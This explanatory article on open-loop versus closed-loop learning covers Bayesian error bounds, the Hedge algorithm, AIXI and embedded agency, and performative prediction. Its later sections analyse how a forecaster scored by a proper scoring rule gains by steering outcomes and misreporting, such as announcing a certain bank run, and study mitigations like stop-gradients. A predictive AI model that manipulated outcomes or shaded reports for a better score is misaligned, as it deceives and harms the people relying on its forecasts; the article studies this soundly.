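# Open-loop and closed-loop learning: prediction when a learner's beliefs affect what it observes

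## Two kinds of learner

A learner is closed-loop if its beliefs, forecasts or actions influence the data it receives, and open-loop if they don't. A learner here is anything that revises its expectations in light of what it observes, such as a person, a firm, a statistical procedure or a computer program. Learning theorists, economists, sociologists and researchers on artificial agents all use the distinction, mostly under different names. It matters because many of the strongest guarantees about learning from evidence assume that the learner is open-loop.

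An astronomer who forecasts solar eclipses is an open-loop learner. She uses each eclipse she observes to correct her model, but her forecasts have no effect on when eclipses happen, whether or not they are published or accurate. An economist who publishes a forecast that a particular bank will suffer a run is a closed-loop learner, because the forecast can affect the outcome. If enough depositors read it and withdraw their money, the bank fails and the forecast comes true. If the central bank reads it first and lends the bank money, the run never happens and the forecast turns out false. In both cases, the economist learns from an outcome that the forecast helped cause.

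Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, drew much the same contrast between Halley's comet, whose orbit no prediction alters, and an invented bank of 1932, which was solvent until a rumour of insolvency led depositors to withdraw their money. A footnote covers the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that makes the prophecy fail. Merton thought that predictions alter outcomes only in human affairs. That is right for predictions that work by being heard, but a robot that knocks over a cup also changes what it will see next, without anyone hearing a prediction.

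### How the loop closes

One round of learning runs like this:

belief → output → world → observation → updated belief

A learner uses its belief to produce an output, which may be a forecast or an action. It then observes part of what happens in the world, revises the belief, and begins the next round. The economist's output affects what happens in the world, while the astronomer's does not. To be open-loop, a learner's output must also have no effect on which part of the world it observes. An astronomer who chooses where to point a telescope doesn't change the sky, but she is a closed-loop learner because her choice determines which data she gets.

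*Partial Agency*, an online essay on the theory of agents, treats the pursuit of truth as changing beliefs to fit reality, and never the reverse. An open-loop learner can correct a mismatch only in this way, while a closed-loop learner can also change reality to fit its beliefs. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of machine-learning research on predictions that affect what they predict, accordingly describes two ways of doing well at such prediction, one of which is to steer the population towards more profitable behaviour.

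A learner's output can affect its later data by three routes. In the most familiar, people hear the forecast and act on it, as the depositors do. Election forecasts affect turnout this way, and economic forecasts affect prices. The influence may be narrow. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient's risk of heart disease from age and smoking history. The prediction influences the treatment, and so the disease, but it cannot change how much the patient smoked.

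A learner may also act on its belief itself. A chess player's moves, for example, change the position both players face. Other actions only select what the learner sees, without changing the world. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008), a doctoral thesis on idealised learning agents, describes a machine with several levers, each of which pays out with its own fixed probability. Pulling a lever does not alter the odds, but a player who never pulls the third lever won't find out what it pays. Legg still classes this as an active environment.

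In the remaining route, the learner's output becomes its own input, without an audience or any action on the outside world. One example is a program that writes text one word at a time, reading its earlier words before choosing the next. Another is a world model, a program that predicts what an agent would observe next, when it runs forward on its own predictions. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) reports that many such models look strong when given the true history but degrade sharply when they must continue from histories they generated themselves.

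In practice the routes combine. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, describes a cycle in which an organisation deploys a model, the model's predictions influence the environment, and the organisation retrains the model on the resulting data. Its claim that this happens whenever a prediction concerns people seems too strong. An election forecast kept in a sealed envelope concerns people but changes no votes. The same forecaster, using the same method, becomes a closed-loop learner once the forecast is released to the press. *Performative Prediction* makes a weaker, more plausible conjecture, that any *significant* social prediction problem has some aspect of the effect. The learner's resources also matter. Legg counts predicting the stock market as a passive problem for anyone without enough money to move the market.

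It may not be possible to tell from a learner's record alone whether its predictions affected what it observed; one also has to know how the data came about. In Merton's example, someone who predicted a bank's ruin can cite its failure as proof of having been right all along, although the bank would have survived without the rumour. Perdomo gives a mathematical version, in which a forecaster shapes outcomes and still matches them so well that someone inspecting the data would conclude that it had no influence and simply predicted very well.

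### Priors, hypotheses and regret

Much of the theory represents beliefs as probabilities. The learner starts with a hypothesis class, which is the set of possible worlds it gives some weight, and a prior, which is the weight it gives each of them before seeing any data. Bayesian updating multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the observed data, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

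In an example from Legg, a coin has two heads, two tails, or one of each, and the learner gives each possibility a prior of 1/3. Four tosses all land heads. The probability of this result is 0 for the two-tailed coin, 1/16 for the fair coin and 1 for the two-headed coin. After rescaling to sum to 1, the learner believes with probability 16/17 that the coin has two heads and with probability 1/17 that it is fair. Averaging over these two possibilities, it forecasts heads on the next toss with probability 16/17 × 1 + 1/17 × 1/2 = 33/34, or about 97%.

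If the real coin is one of those three, the problem is realizable, meaning the true world is in the hypothesis class. If it is, say, a bent coin that lands heads six times in ten, the learner is misspecified. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) gives the example of a fair coin and a learner who allows only for coins with a 25%, 30%, 60% or 90% chance of heads. After enough tosses, this learner becomes confident that the chance of heads is 60%, the closest fit of the four.

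A learner's regret is its loss minus the loss of the best fixed alternative on the data that actually occurred. Suppose the loss on each toss is −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the learner gave to the side that came up. In Legg's example, the learner gives heads probabilities of 1/2, 5/6, 9/10 and 17/18 on four tosses that all land heads, so its losses are about 1, 0.26, 0.15 and 0.08 bits. Someone certain of heads would have lost nothing, so the regret is about 1.5 bits. It never passes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, however many more heads follow. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of their world, gives the general rule that a Bayesian learner's loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in its class by at most an amount determined by that hypothesis's prior weight. This holds even if none of the hypotheses is true.

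The example turns out differently when the forecasts affect the tosses. Suppose a conjuror has a two-headed coin and a fair one, and hears each forecast before choosing which to toss. The conjuror tosses the fair coin if the forecast of heads is above 95%, and the two-headed coin otherwise. The learner has the same prior as before. The first four tosses come up heads and the forecast reaches 97%, so the conjuror switches to the fair coin. Further heads keep the forecast high, but eventually a tail comes up, which rules out the two-headed coin. The learner is now certain that the coin is fair and forecasts 50%, so the conjuror goes back to the two-headed coin. From then on, every toss comes up heads and the forecast stays at 50%.

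The learner calculated correctly, but its three hypotheses all describe a coin unaffected by forecasts, so none of them matches the true world. Adding the conjuror's rule to the hypothesis class would fix this misspecification. But a learner who knew the rule would still have no accurate forecast to announce, because no forecast is a fixed point, meaning one that stays accurate once the world has reacted to it.

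Regret also becomes harder to interpret. A policy is a rule that gives the learner's next action, here its next forecast, for every possible history. A simple example is "always forecast 99% heads". On the endless run of heads, the stuck learner loses 1 bit per toss, while this policy, scored on the same tosses, loses about 0.015. But if the learner had followed the policy, the conjuror would have tossed the fair coin throughout, and the loss would have averaged about 3.3 bits per toss. Policy regret instead scores the alternative policy on the data it would have produced. For an open-loop learner, the two kinds of regret are always equal.

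### Other names, and one false friend

Legg's word for open-loop settings is "passive", and for closed-loop ones "active". In the thesis an environment is passive if, for every history,

P(next observation | past observations and actions) = P(next observation | past observations).

The definition places no restriction on rewards, so scoring a learner's guesses does not by itself close the loop. For example, a learner that guesses the digits of π one by one and gets more reward for closer guesses is in a passive environment, because its guesses affect its reward but not the digits.

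Economists call data exogenous if the agent's choices don't affect them, and endogenous if they do. Esponda and Pouzo call learning from exogenous data the classical setting of statistics, and credit economists with most of the work on learning from endogenous data. In machine learning, Perdomo writes D(*f*) for the distribution of data that results from using the predictor *f*. Ordinary supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, is the special case where D(*f*) = D(*f*′) for any two predictors *f* and *f*′. Sociologists and philosophers have several names for the case where people hear the forecast. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, lists Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect", "bootstrapped induction" and "Barnesian performativity" among the later rediscoveries of Merton's idea.

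Readers are most likely to be confused by the use of these terms in control engineering, where an open-loop controller is one that acts without looking at the results. *Feedback is central to agency*, another online essay, calls this "feed-forward control" and gives the example of a car that follows a precisely known route with every turn hard-coded. Engineers ask whether observations affect actions, whereas the two kinds of learner differ in whether their outputs affect their observations, so a system can be open-loop in one sense but not the other. The astronomer uses feedback when she revises her forecasts after every eclipse, but she is still an open-loop learner. The car ignores all feedback, yet its turns determine what a camera on its roof will record.

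### Why theory starts with the open loop

The main reason for starting with cases like eclipse forecasting is mathematical, though much of science does resemble them. If the data do not depend on the learner, every learner sees the same data, which makes learners easy to compare. A mistake also does harm only in the round in which it occurs. Legg uses this second feature to explain why Solomonoff induction works so well. Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, gives some weight to every hypothesis that can be written as a computer program, and more weight to those with shorter programs. It can learn to predict any sequence with a computable source because its errors never affect the rest of the sequence.

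A learner that acts loses that protection. A wrong treatment can kill the patient, and one bad move can lose the game. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls the analysis of such settings "immensely more involved than the passive case". Its main subject is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's extension of Solomonoff's predictor to an agent that chooses actions. The convergence results for AIXI are much weaker than those for the predictor. The open-loop theory is still useful here. Legg observes that a chess player has to infer the opponent's strategy from the moves so far, which is ordinary induction, and then work out how to use that knowledge to win.

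Agent foundations asks what good reasoning would be for an agent located inside the world it reasons about, so it has to go beyond both open-loop learners and AIXI. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) pictures Solomonoff's predictor as walled off from its environment except for a slit through which observations arrive. AIXI has a second slit for its actions, which makes it a closed-loop learner, but it is still behind the wall. A real agent has no wall, because it is computed by the same world it is trying to predict.

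One consequence is that a predictor can need more computation than any world it considers. Consider a cut-down Solomonoff predictor that considers only worlds needing at most *t* steps of computation per turn. To consider them all, the predictor must run for more than *t* steps per turn, and so must any world that contains it. It therefore assigns probability zero to its own existence, whatever the value of *t*. Another consequence is that a learner can affect the world in ways that no output channel describes. Soares imagines a box of prizes from which an agent may take one, or all ten if it first carries out a very demanding computation to crack the box open. A thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat, so the agent's thinking can change the outcome before it has announced or done anything.

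These problems don't arise for the astronomer, although she is also part of the world she describes. *Embedded Agency* says that drawing a map of a territory that includes the map is fine if the world "holds still". It contrasts this with mapping a road still under construction, where the builders will see the map and deliberately choose a different route, so any map will be wrong.

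## What can be proved without feedback, and what survives it

In an open-loop problem, a Bayesian learner makes only a limited total error over all time if it gives the true world some prior weight. The proof is a few lines long, and most of them still hold when the learner affects its data, but the result then covers less.

### A limit on total error

Let P(x) be the probability of a sequence of observations x in the true world, and Q(x) the probability that the learner gives it. Q is a mixture, a sum with one term for each hypothesis in the learner's class. Each term is the hypothesis's prior weight times the probability of x under that hypothesis. If the true world has prior weight *w*, then one of the terms is *w* · P(x). No term is negative, so for every sequence, however long,

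Q(x) ≥ *w* · P(x).

Leike's doctoral thesis on agents that learn in unknown environments, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), calls this property dominance. If *w* = 1/1,024, for example, the learner always assigns the actual data at least 1/1,024 of their true probability.

To turn this into a limit on error we need a measure of error. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of a forecast Q from the truth P is

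KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. It is the extra log loss that a forecaster should expect from using Q when the truth is P. It is zero if the two match and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. For a fair coin and a forecast of 75% heads, it is ½ ln(0.5/0.75) + ½ ln(0.5/0.25), or about 0.14 nats.

By dominance, P(x)/Q(x) is at most 1/*w*, so its logarithm is at most ln(1/*w*). The KL divergence is an average of such logarithms, so it can't exceed ln(1/*w*) either. This holds for sequences of any length. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and logarithms turn products into sums, so the divergence for the whole sequence equals the sum of the expected divergences of the individual forecasts. Therefore

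total expected error over all rounds ≤ ln(1/*w*).

If *w* is 2⁻¹⁰, the limit is 10 ln 2, or about 6.9 nats. Each forecast of 75% heads for a fair coin uses up 0.14 nats, so the learner can expect to make a mistake of that size at most 48 times, however long it forecasts. The same inequality, with *w* = 1/3, gives the cap of log₂ 3 bits on regret in Legg's coin example.

The limit is easier to picture when the true world is deterministic. Suppose the learner always guesses the symbol it considers most likely. When it guesses wrong, it must have given the actual symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so Q(x) falls by at least half. Since P(x) is 1, Q(x) cannot fall below 2⁻¹⁰, so the learner can guess wrong at most ten times.

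In a random world, even someone who knew the true probabilities would sometimes guess wrong. The learner's extra wrong guesses, beyond those that person would make, can keep accumulating, at worst roughly in proportion to the square root of that person's total. Leike shows that the extra wrong guesses keep accumulating only if the true probabilities come close to 50%. If there are two possible symbols and the true probabilities always stay at least 10 percentage points away from 50%, the learner is expected to make at most 6.9/0.1, or about 69, extra wrong guesses over all time.

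Solomonoff induction is the case where the class contains all computable worlds. A world's prior weight is 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A ten-bit program gives the limit of 6.9 nats given above, and a 1,000-bit program gives 693. Switching programming languages changes these lengths by at most a constant, but the constant can be large. Leike also points out that, although the total error is small, the predictor's confidence in the right answer on a deterministic sequence approaches 100% more slowly than any computable function. There is therefore no general way to calculate when the errors will be over.

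### Experts instead of a true world

The Bayesian limit requires the true world to be in the class. Prediction with expert advice does not need this assumption, but its guarantee is only relative. In each round the learner follows one of N experts, which may be people, models or fixed rules. It then observes the loss, from 0 to 1, that it would have had from following each expert. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, sets this up as a table of losses that an adversary can fill in any way it likes before the game begins.

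The standard method is the Hedge algorithm, due to Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire:

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. After seeing the losses, multiply each expert's weight by e^(−η × its loss), and go on to the next round.

The learning rate η controls how quickly Hedge reduces the weight of experts that do badly. For N experts and T rounds, the usual choice is η = √(8 ln N / T). *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) reports that the expected regret is then at most √((T/2) ln N). With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.043, so a loss of 1 cuts an expert's weight by about 4%. The expected regret is at most about 107, or roughly 0.01 per round.

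The proof follows the total weight of all the experts, which starts at N. Let L be the best expert's total loss. By the end, the total weight is at least the best expert's own weight, e^(−ηL). This is the dominance argument again, since it uses only the fact that a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. There is also an upper limit on the total weight. In a round where Hedge's expected loss is *h*, a standard inequality shows that the total shrinks to at most e^(−η*h* + η²/8) times its previous size. Write H for Hedge's expected loss over the entire game. Combining the two limits and taking logarithms gives

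H − L ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

In the example each term on the right is about 54, which gives the 107.

*Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) describes Hedge's new weights as a posterior distribution over the experts. If the loss is log loss and η is 1, e^(−loss) is the probability that the expert gave to what happened, so step 3 is Bayes' rule.

No algorithm can improve on the √(T ln N) rate in the worst case, according to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018). To see why, suppose a separate fair coin toss sets each expert's loss in each round to 0 or 1. Over 10,000 rounds, any learner loses 5,000 on average, as does any particular expert, but the luckiest of ten experts typically loses about 77 less. So no learner can guarantee a regret below about 77, and Hedge's guarantee of 107 is close to that.

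*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* compares the two kinds of guarantee. Expert methods do well in any environment, but only relative to the experts they started with. Solomonoff's predictor competes with every other predictor on average, provided the world is computable. The article describes assumptions about strategies as philosophically more comfortable than assumptions about the world. The case for that preference is stronger when the world can react to the learner, because it is then harder to be sure that the assumed class of worlds contains the true one.

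### The same proof with the loop closed

Now suppose that the learner acts. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, lets the probability of each observation depend on the action just taken and on everything before it. A hypothesis about such a world has to give the probability of each observation in light of the actions so far. Write P(x; a) for the product of the true probabilities along a history with actions a and observations x, and Q(x; a) for the learner's mixture. The mixture is still a sum, and one of its terms is still the true world's, so

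Q(x; a) ≥ *w* · P(x; a).

The probability of a complete history also depends on how likely the learner's policy was to choose each action. But the policy depends only on the history, so it contributes the same factors to the true probability and to the learner's. These factors cancel in the ratio of the two probabilities, which is still at most 1/*w*. So the total expected error is still at most ln(1/*w*), as long as each forecast concerns the next observation *given the action just taken*. With *w* = 2⁻¹⁰ the limit is 6.9 nats, as before. The policy can depend on the learner's beliefs in any way, and the world can react strongly to the learner's actions, provided that the world, including its reactions, is in the class.

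However, the "expected" error is now an average over the histories that this learner's own policy produces, whereas for an open-loop learner it is an average over data that any other learner would also have seen. Two learners with the same prior and different policies each get a limit of 6.9 nats, but for different sets of histories. This is an on-path guarantee, meaning that it covers only the situations that the learner's behaviour brings about. Off-path situations, which it never brings about, don't enter the average.

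Published results agree with this. Leike proves that for any world in the class and any policy, a Bayesian learner's estimate of the policy's total future reward converges to the true value with probability 1. (Later rewards count for less, so that the total is finite.) Leike credits Hutter's 2005 book on AIXI with a weaker version, in which the estimate converges on average. This is consistent with the much weaker convergence results for AIXI, because AIXI can accurately predict the results of its own policy even if that policy isn't the best one. *Open Problems* treats the convergence of AIXI's predictions, even over an unlimited future, as good news, but warns that it can be slow.

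### Nothing follows about actions not taken

A learner faces a machine with two levers and considers two possible worlds. Lever A pays out half the time in both. Lever B pays out 90% of the time in the true world, which has a prior of 1/4, and 10% of the time in the other, which has a prior of 3/4. The learner expects B to pay out 30% of the time, so it pulls A. The results of pulling A are equally likely in both worlds, so they provide no evidence about which world is the true one. If the learner always pulls the lever that currently looks better, the odds stay at three to one against the true world forever. Its forecasts for A are exactly right from the first pull, which is more than the on-path guarantee requires, but its forecast for B stays 60 percentage points too low.

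For an open-loop learner this can't happen. An astronomer who doubts her model can check a rival model against the same eclipses.

A Bayesian agent that maximises long-run reward explores when it expects exploring to increase that reward, so it might try B a few times where the short-sighted lever-puller would not. But its prior may lead it to expect disaster from exploring. Leike constructs such a "dogmatic prior" for any computable deterministic policy. Each possible world gets a twin, which behaves identically as long as the agent follows the policy but gives it zero reward forever once it deviates. Suppose the twins get 99% of the prior weight and the originals 1%. While the agent follows the policy, it observes the same things in a world as in its twin, so the split stays at 99 to 1. With rewards scaled to run from 0 to 1, the agent expects at most 0.01 from deviating. It therefore keeps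 to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, however much better the alternatives really are.

The true world is in the class throughout, and the agent's on-path predictions are the same as they would have been under the original prior. So we can't infer from on-path accuracy, however high, that the off-path beliefs are reasonable. Leike concludes that an agent learns the value of the actions it takes but not, in general, the value of other actions. A guarantee about those requires an extra assumption about either the prior or how much the agent explores.

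### Worlds outside the class, and forecasts with no right answer

The results so far assume that the true world is in the class, but a world that depends on the learner may not be. Suppose a world computes the learner's forecast in each round and then produces whichever of heads or tails the learner considered less likely. The learner gives each observation a probability of at most 1/2, so after eleven rounds Q(x) is at most 2⁻¹¹. If this world had a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰, dominance would require Q(x) to be at least 2⁻¹⁰, because the world is deterministic, and this contradicts the first bound. Any smaller positive weight leads to the same contradiction after more rounds, so the world must have zero weight.

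*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses this argument to show that no program can compute Solomonoff's predictor. If one could, another program could compute the contrary sequence, which would then be in the class of computable worlds after all. Worlds that aren't hostile can also fall outside the class. AIXI allows for every computable world but is not computable itself, so it gives no weight to a world that contains a second AIXI. The Bayesian guarantee doesn't apply there because it needs a positive weight *w* on the true world, and what the learner comes to believe can depend on its own behaviour.

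This learner has described the world badly. If it treats its own forecast as an action, the contrary world follows a very simple rule, "produce the opposite of whatever the forecast favours", and the class can include that rule. The limit of ln(1/*w*) then applies again, but only to predictions of what happens *after* a given forecast. As with the conjuror, the learner can know the rule perfectly and still have no accurate forecast to give.

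There can also be more than one accurate forecast. If a confident prediction of a bank run causes one, and a confident prediction of calm keeps depositors calm, either forecast will be accurate. An economist who knew exactly how depositors react would still have to choose between them. In the open-loop case, the true probability of the next observation is a single number, and the learner's forecasts converge to it. In the closed-loop case, that probability depends on the learner's forecast, and accuracy alone may not determine which forecast to make.

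### What regret still measures

Hedge avoids this problem because its guarantee doesn't require the true world to be in any class. The proof also holds under a good deal of feedback. The total weight is at least the best expert's weight wherever the losses come from, and the limit on how fast the total shrinks holds for any losses fixed before Hedge makes its random pick for the round. The losses can therefore depend on everything Hedge did in earlier rounds, and even on its current weights, and the regret over 10,000 rounds with ten experts is still at most about 107.

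Step 3 of Hedge, as it stands, requires every expert's loss. A doctor who gives a patient one treatment doesn't see what the other treatments would have done, and *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* uses this as its standard example of limited feedback.

Feedback changes what regret means, even when the learner sees all the losses, because the rewards then depend on what the algorithm chose. *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (2026) includes a proof of Hedge's guarantee for rewards that an adversary fixes in advance, and notes that the best action in that case depends only on those rewards.

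Suppose a shop uses Hedge to choose between a high and a low price each day, and a high price drives away some of the next day's customers. After a low-price day, the shop earns 1.0 at the high price and 0.8 at the low one. After a high-price day, those earnings fall to 0.5 and 0.4. The high price earns more on every day taken alone, so Hedge soon chooses it almost every day, and the shop makes about 0.5 a day. Hedge's regret is small because, with the customers the shop had each day, the low price would usually have earned only 0.4. But charging the low price from the start would have earned 0.8 a day.

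Policy regret makes this second comparison, and Leike uses it for agents that act. It is much harder to keep small. In a general environment, no learner can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because an early mistake may lead into a trap, a state from which the learner can no longer reach good outcomes.

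## Forecasts that change what they forecast

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so make itself wrong. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani published a formal reply in 1954, as did Herbert Simon. As *Performative Prediction* recounts, Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which influence nothing, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction can still come true after people have reacted to it. They studied the price of a commodity whose suppliers plan around the forecast, while Simon studied election forecasts, which can win votes for the leading candidate or the underdog.

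In the simplest case, a forecaster announces a single probability *p* for an event, such as a bank run. Once people have heard *p*, the chance of the event is f(*p*). The forecast is accurate if f(*p*) = *p*, meaning that *p* is a fixed point of f. A forecaster who knows how people will react and wants to report honestly therefore has to announce a fixed point.

### When an accurate forecast exists

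Suppose f is continuous, so a tiny change in the forecast never makes the chance of the event jump. At *p* = 0, the gap f(*p*) − *p* is f(0), which can't be negative because it is a probability. At *p* = 1, the gap is f(1) − 1, which can't be positive. The gap is also continuous, so it must be zero for some *p* from 0 to 1, and there f(*p*) = *p*. The 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this result to forecasts of several quantities at once.

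So a public forecast can still be correct, but the theorem doesn't identify which forecast that is. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know all of f, including how much people will believe the forecast. The fixed point depends on that degree of belief, so a correct forecast may exist that no forecaster ever finds.

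Palacio-Vera's own model drops this requirement and lets people revise their expectations after each error. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be crowded. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. If a significant share of the group are hermits, behaviour settles into a stable equilibrium, and a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast, a public forecast can be correct even where a private one could not be, because it creates the expectations that produce the outcome.

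Without continuity, f may never equal *p*, as the conjuror with two coins shows. The chance of heads dropped from 100% to 50% once the forecast passed 95%, so f jumped from above *p* to below it. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some authors think that continuous reactions are unrealistic in social life and that the 1954 result rarely applies.

That objection seems weaker when nobody knows exactly where the jump is. Suppose the conjuror picks a new threshold at random between 90% and 100% before each toss. The chance of heads then falls steadily from 100% to 50% as the forecast rises over that range, and a forecast of 91.7% is accurate. A crowd whose members react at different thresholds smooths f in a similar way, but a single official following a published rule does not. There are also concerns besides continuity. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic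 events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved model economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

There can also be too many accurate forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that forecasts a bank run, where

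f(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so all three forecasts are accurate. Depositors would presumably prefer the newspaper to announce 10%, but whether it does depends on how it chooses its forecasts.

### A proper scoring rule can reward a false report

The usual way to get honest forecasts is to pay for them with a scoring rule, which assigns a score to each combination of forecast and outcome. The Brier loss, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% loses 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If the event's true chance is *q*, the expected loss is

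*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term measures how unpredictable the event is, and the second measures how inaccurate the forecast is. If the forecaster has no influence on *q*, only the second term depends on the forecast, and the best report is *p* = *q*. A scoring rule with this property is called proper, or strictly proper if no other report does equally well. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) notes that John McCarthy's early paper on the subject, from 1956, explicitly assumed that the forecaster can't influence the event.

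When *q* = f(*p*), the forecast affects both terms. If f(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*, for example, a higher forecast makes the event more likely, and the only fixed point is 0.5.

| Forecast | Chance of the event | Unpredictability | Inaccuracy | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.2275 | 0.01 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

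The expected loss simplifies to 0.2 + 0.2*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 0.5, the only accurate forecast. A forecaster who cares only about the score will announce either 0 or 1. Both have the same expected loss, although announcing 0 makes the chance of the event 20% and announcing 1 makes it 80%. Perdomo proves that predictors that use detailed information about each person can also make forecasts that match outcomes perfectly but have the highest loss of any available.

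The problem is milder when the forecast has less influence on the event. If f(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.2*p*, the fixed point is 0.375, with an expected loss of 0.2344. The forecaster can lower the loss to 0.2333 by announcing 1/3, even though the chance of the event is then 0.3667 and the report is about 3 percentage points too low. Understating the chance adds 0.0011 to the loss through inaccuracy but reduces it by 0.0022 by making the event slightly more predictable.

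In the bank-run example, the reward for a false report is larger. A forecast of 10% or 90% would be accurate and give an expected Brier loss of 0.09. Announcing that a run is certain makes its probability 94.6% and gives an expected loss of 0.054, the lowest of any forecast. A newspaper that minimised its expected Brier loss would therefore make this announcement and cause a run in nearly every case, even though a forecast of 10% would have been accurate.

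### How far off the reports can be

One formula covers all these cases. Every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event comes from a convex (upward-curving) function G, where G(*p*) is the expected score of a forecaster who reports *p* when the true chance is *p*. Write g for the slope of G. The expected score from reporting *p* when the true chance is *q* is then G(*p*) + g(*p*)(*q* − *p*). Substituting f(*p*) for *q* and differentiating shows how the score changes as the report rises:

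g′(*p*)(f(*p*) − *p*) + g(*p*)f′(*p*).

The first part pulls the forecast towards accuracy and is zero at a fixed point. The second part, the reward for influence, usually remains at a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, so the forecaster gains by moving away. For the Brier score, G(*p*) is −*p*(1 − *p*) and g(*p*) is 2*p* − 1, so the reward for influence is zero only if the fixed point is exactly 50% or if small changes in the forecast have no effect there. In the first linear example the fixed point is 50%, but it is a minimum of the score.

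Oesterheld and colleagues show that such coincidences have probability zero under fairly mild conditions. If we draw a smooth response f at random from a suitably spread-out distribution, almost surely no fixed point strictly between the extremes maximises the score. They also prove that, for any strictly proper rule, there are responses with exactly one fixed point for which some other report scores better than the fixed point. Such responses exist even among those where a change in the forecast always moves the outcome by less than the change itself.

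The same formula limits the error. For the Brier score, the best report differs from the resulting chance of the event by at most

|f′(*p*)| × |*p* − ½|.

With f(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.2*p* and a report of 1/3, this is 0.2 × 1/6, or 3.3 percentage points, which matches the error we found. Errors are largest for reports near 0 or 1. If f(*p*) = 0.1 + 0.2*p*, the best report is 0, although the event then happens 10% of the time. In simulations with straight-line responses, Oesterheld and colleagues found that errors can reach the worst-case limit for slopes up to 0.5, where the limit is 25 percentage points. At steeper slopes the largest errors shrink, partly because no report can go below 0 or above 1.

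They also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, using randomly generated linear responses. In the 948 cases that finished, the average distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. Random responses are a crude model of how a real public responds, so this result mainly shows that sizeable errors can occur without a specially constructed example.

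With only two outcomes, a different proper scoring rule can make the error as small as we like, provided we know a limit on the slope of f. In these rules, g grows exponentially. For slopes up to 0.6, g(*p*) = e^(60*p*) keeps the error to at most one percentage point. If f(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*, a forecaster scored by this rule announces 52.5%, and the event happens 51.5% of the time.

The rule penalizes the same small misreport about 22,000 times as heavily when the true chance is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. A human forecaster would need to face enormous stakes in the first case and trivial ones in the second, and a program trained on these scores might learn very little about events with chances near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every rule with such a guarantee, the stakes vary exponentially in this way. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily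 small. The rule also rewards some fixed points more than others. Because G is convex, the best-scoring fixed point is always the highest or the lowest one, regardless of what the people affected would want.

Boeken and colleagues propose scoring forecasts only on an estimate of their inaccuracy. For a yes-or-no event, this is possible if the same forecast leads to two independent outcomes, say in two similar towns. The estimate is the product of the two differences between outcome and forecast. On average it equals (f(*p*) − *p*)², which is zero at a fixed point and positive elsewhere, so making the event more predictable doesn't by itself improve the score. The method doesn't work for one-off events, such as the failure of a particular bank.

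### Leaving out one's own influence

Another approach is to change how the forecaster searches for a good report. Many learning programs improve through small steps along a gradient, the direction in which their score rises fastest. With a stop-gradient, the program treats some quantity as constant when working out that direction, even though the quantity varies. Treutlein and Hudson analyse a predictor with a stop-gradient in front of f(*p*), which adjusts its report as if the chance of the event were fixed.

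In the formula above, the stop-gradient removes the reward for influence and leaves g′(*p*)(f(*p*) − *p*), which moves the forecast towards f(*p*). Suppose f(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p* and the current forecast is 10%, so the event has a 26% chance. A predictor that follows the full gradient lowers its forecast, because the loss falls as *p* approaches zero. A predictor with the stop-gradient raises its forecast towards 26%. This also raises the chance of the event, and with small steps the forecast ends up at 50%, where it is accurate.

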